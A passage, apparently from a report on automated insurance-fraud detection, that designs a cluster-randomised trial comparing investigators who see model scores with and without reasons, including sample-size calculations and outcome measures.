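- In the 2024 data, the loss may have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.
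- Choosing the better performer after seeing the results flatters it slightly, because some of its lead will be luck. An insurer has to choose in advance.

Like the payment-fraud experiments, these studies also measured mostly quick judgements, so they are more relevant to handlers than to investigators.

### A trial that would settle more

An insurer could use one trial to compare decision support with full automation and to measure the effect of giving investigators reasons for referrals. It would randomly assign its investigation teams to two groups. Both groups would receive referrals and scores from the same model, but only one would see the reasons. For every claim, the software would also record whether it would have paid, investigated or refused, using thresholds fixed beforehand. The insurer would not carry out these automatic decisions or show them to the investigators.

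The comparison group needs the score because otherwise the trial couldn't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the reasons. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study of anaesthetists for comparing doctors who had predictions and explanations with doctors who had neither. That study therefore provided no evidence about the explanations themselves.

Assigning whole teams to work either with or without the model's reasons keeps the groups separate. An investigator who sees reasons on half of her cases will learn which features raise the model's score and apply that knowledge to the other half, and she may tell her colleagues.

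Suppose the aim is to detect a rise in precision from 30% to 35%, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level. The number of investigated claims needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65] / 0.05²

or about 1,370. The invented insurer could investigate that many in both groups in just under two years if it assigned claims one by one.

Randomising teams requires more claims, because claims within a team resemble each other. The team may share a manager, a region or a habit of closing small claims. The usual correction multiplies the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per team and ρ measures how similar claims within a team are. With 100 claims per team and a ρ of only 0.01, each group needs about 2,730 claims, or 28 teams.

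Running the trial for longer can't fully make up for having too few teams. At the same ρ, eight teams never provide more information than 800 independent claims, however many claims they investigate, and each group needs at least 14 teams to reach the equivalent of 1,370. Several insurers would therefore have to take part. All their teams could start without reasons and begin receiving them on randomly chosen dates. Each team's results could then be compared with its own earlier results, and no investigator would have to forget what they had learned from the reasons.

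Precision alone would be a poor measure of success, because investigators can raise it by taking only the cases most likely to be fraud. If teams accept 1,000 referrals and find 390 frauds, their precision is 39% and they gain $1.54 million after costs. If they accepted 500 and found 250, precision would rise to 50% but the gain would fall to $1.1 million. The trial should therefore compare the net gain from the same number of referrals, the number of honest claimants investigated and how long they waited.

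Someone outside the teams should judge whether the evidence proves fraud, using files that don't show the score or the reasons for it. The insurer also has to investigate a random sample of declined referrals and low-scoring claims. Otherwise it could check the automatic decisions only on claims that investigators had chosen to pursue.

The recorded decisions would show how many honest claimants the software would have refused, and how many frauds it would have stopped that investigators missed. But a firm conclusion about the highest scores could take years. If the software would have refused 100 claims and 90 proved fraudulent, the 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate would run from about 83% to 94%, which includes the 86.7% at which automatic refusal becomes worthwhile.

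Because the trial recorded decisions without carrying them out, it protected claimants but couldn't show how many honest customers would give up after an automatic refusal, or whether fraudsters would learn to stay below the threshold. An insurer could study the first question by surveying customers whose claims it had wrongly refused in the past, though those who never complained would be the hardest to find.
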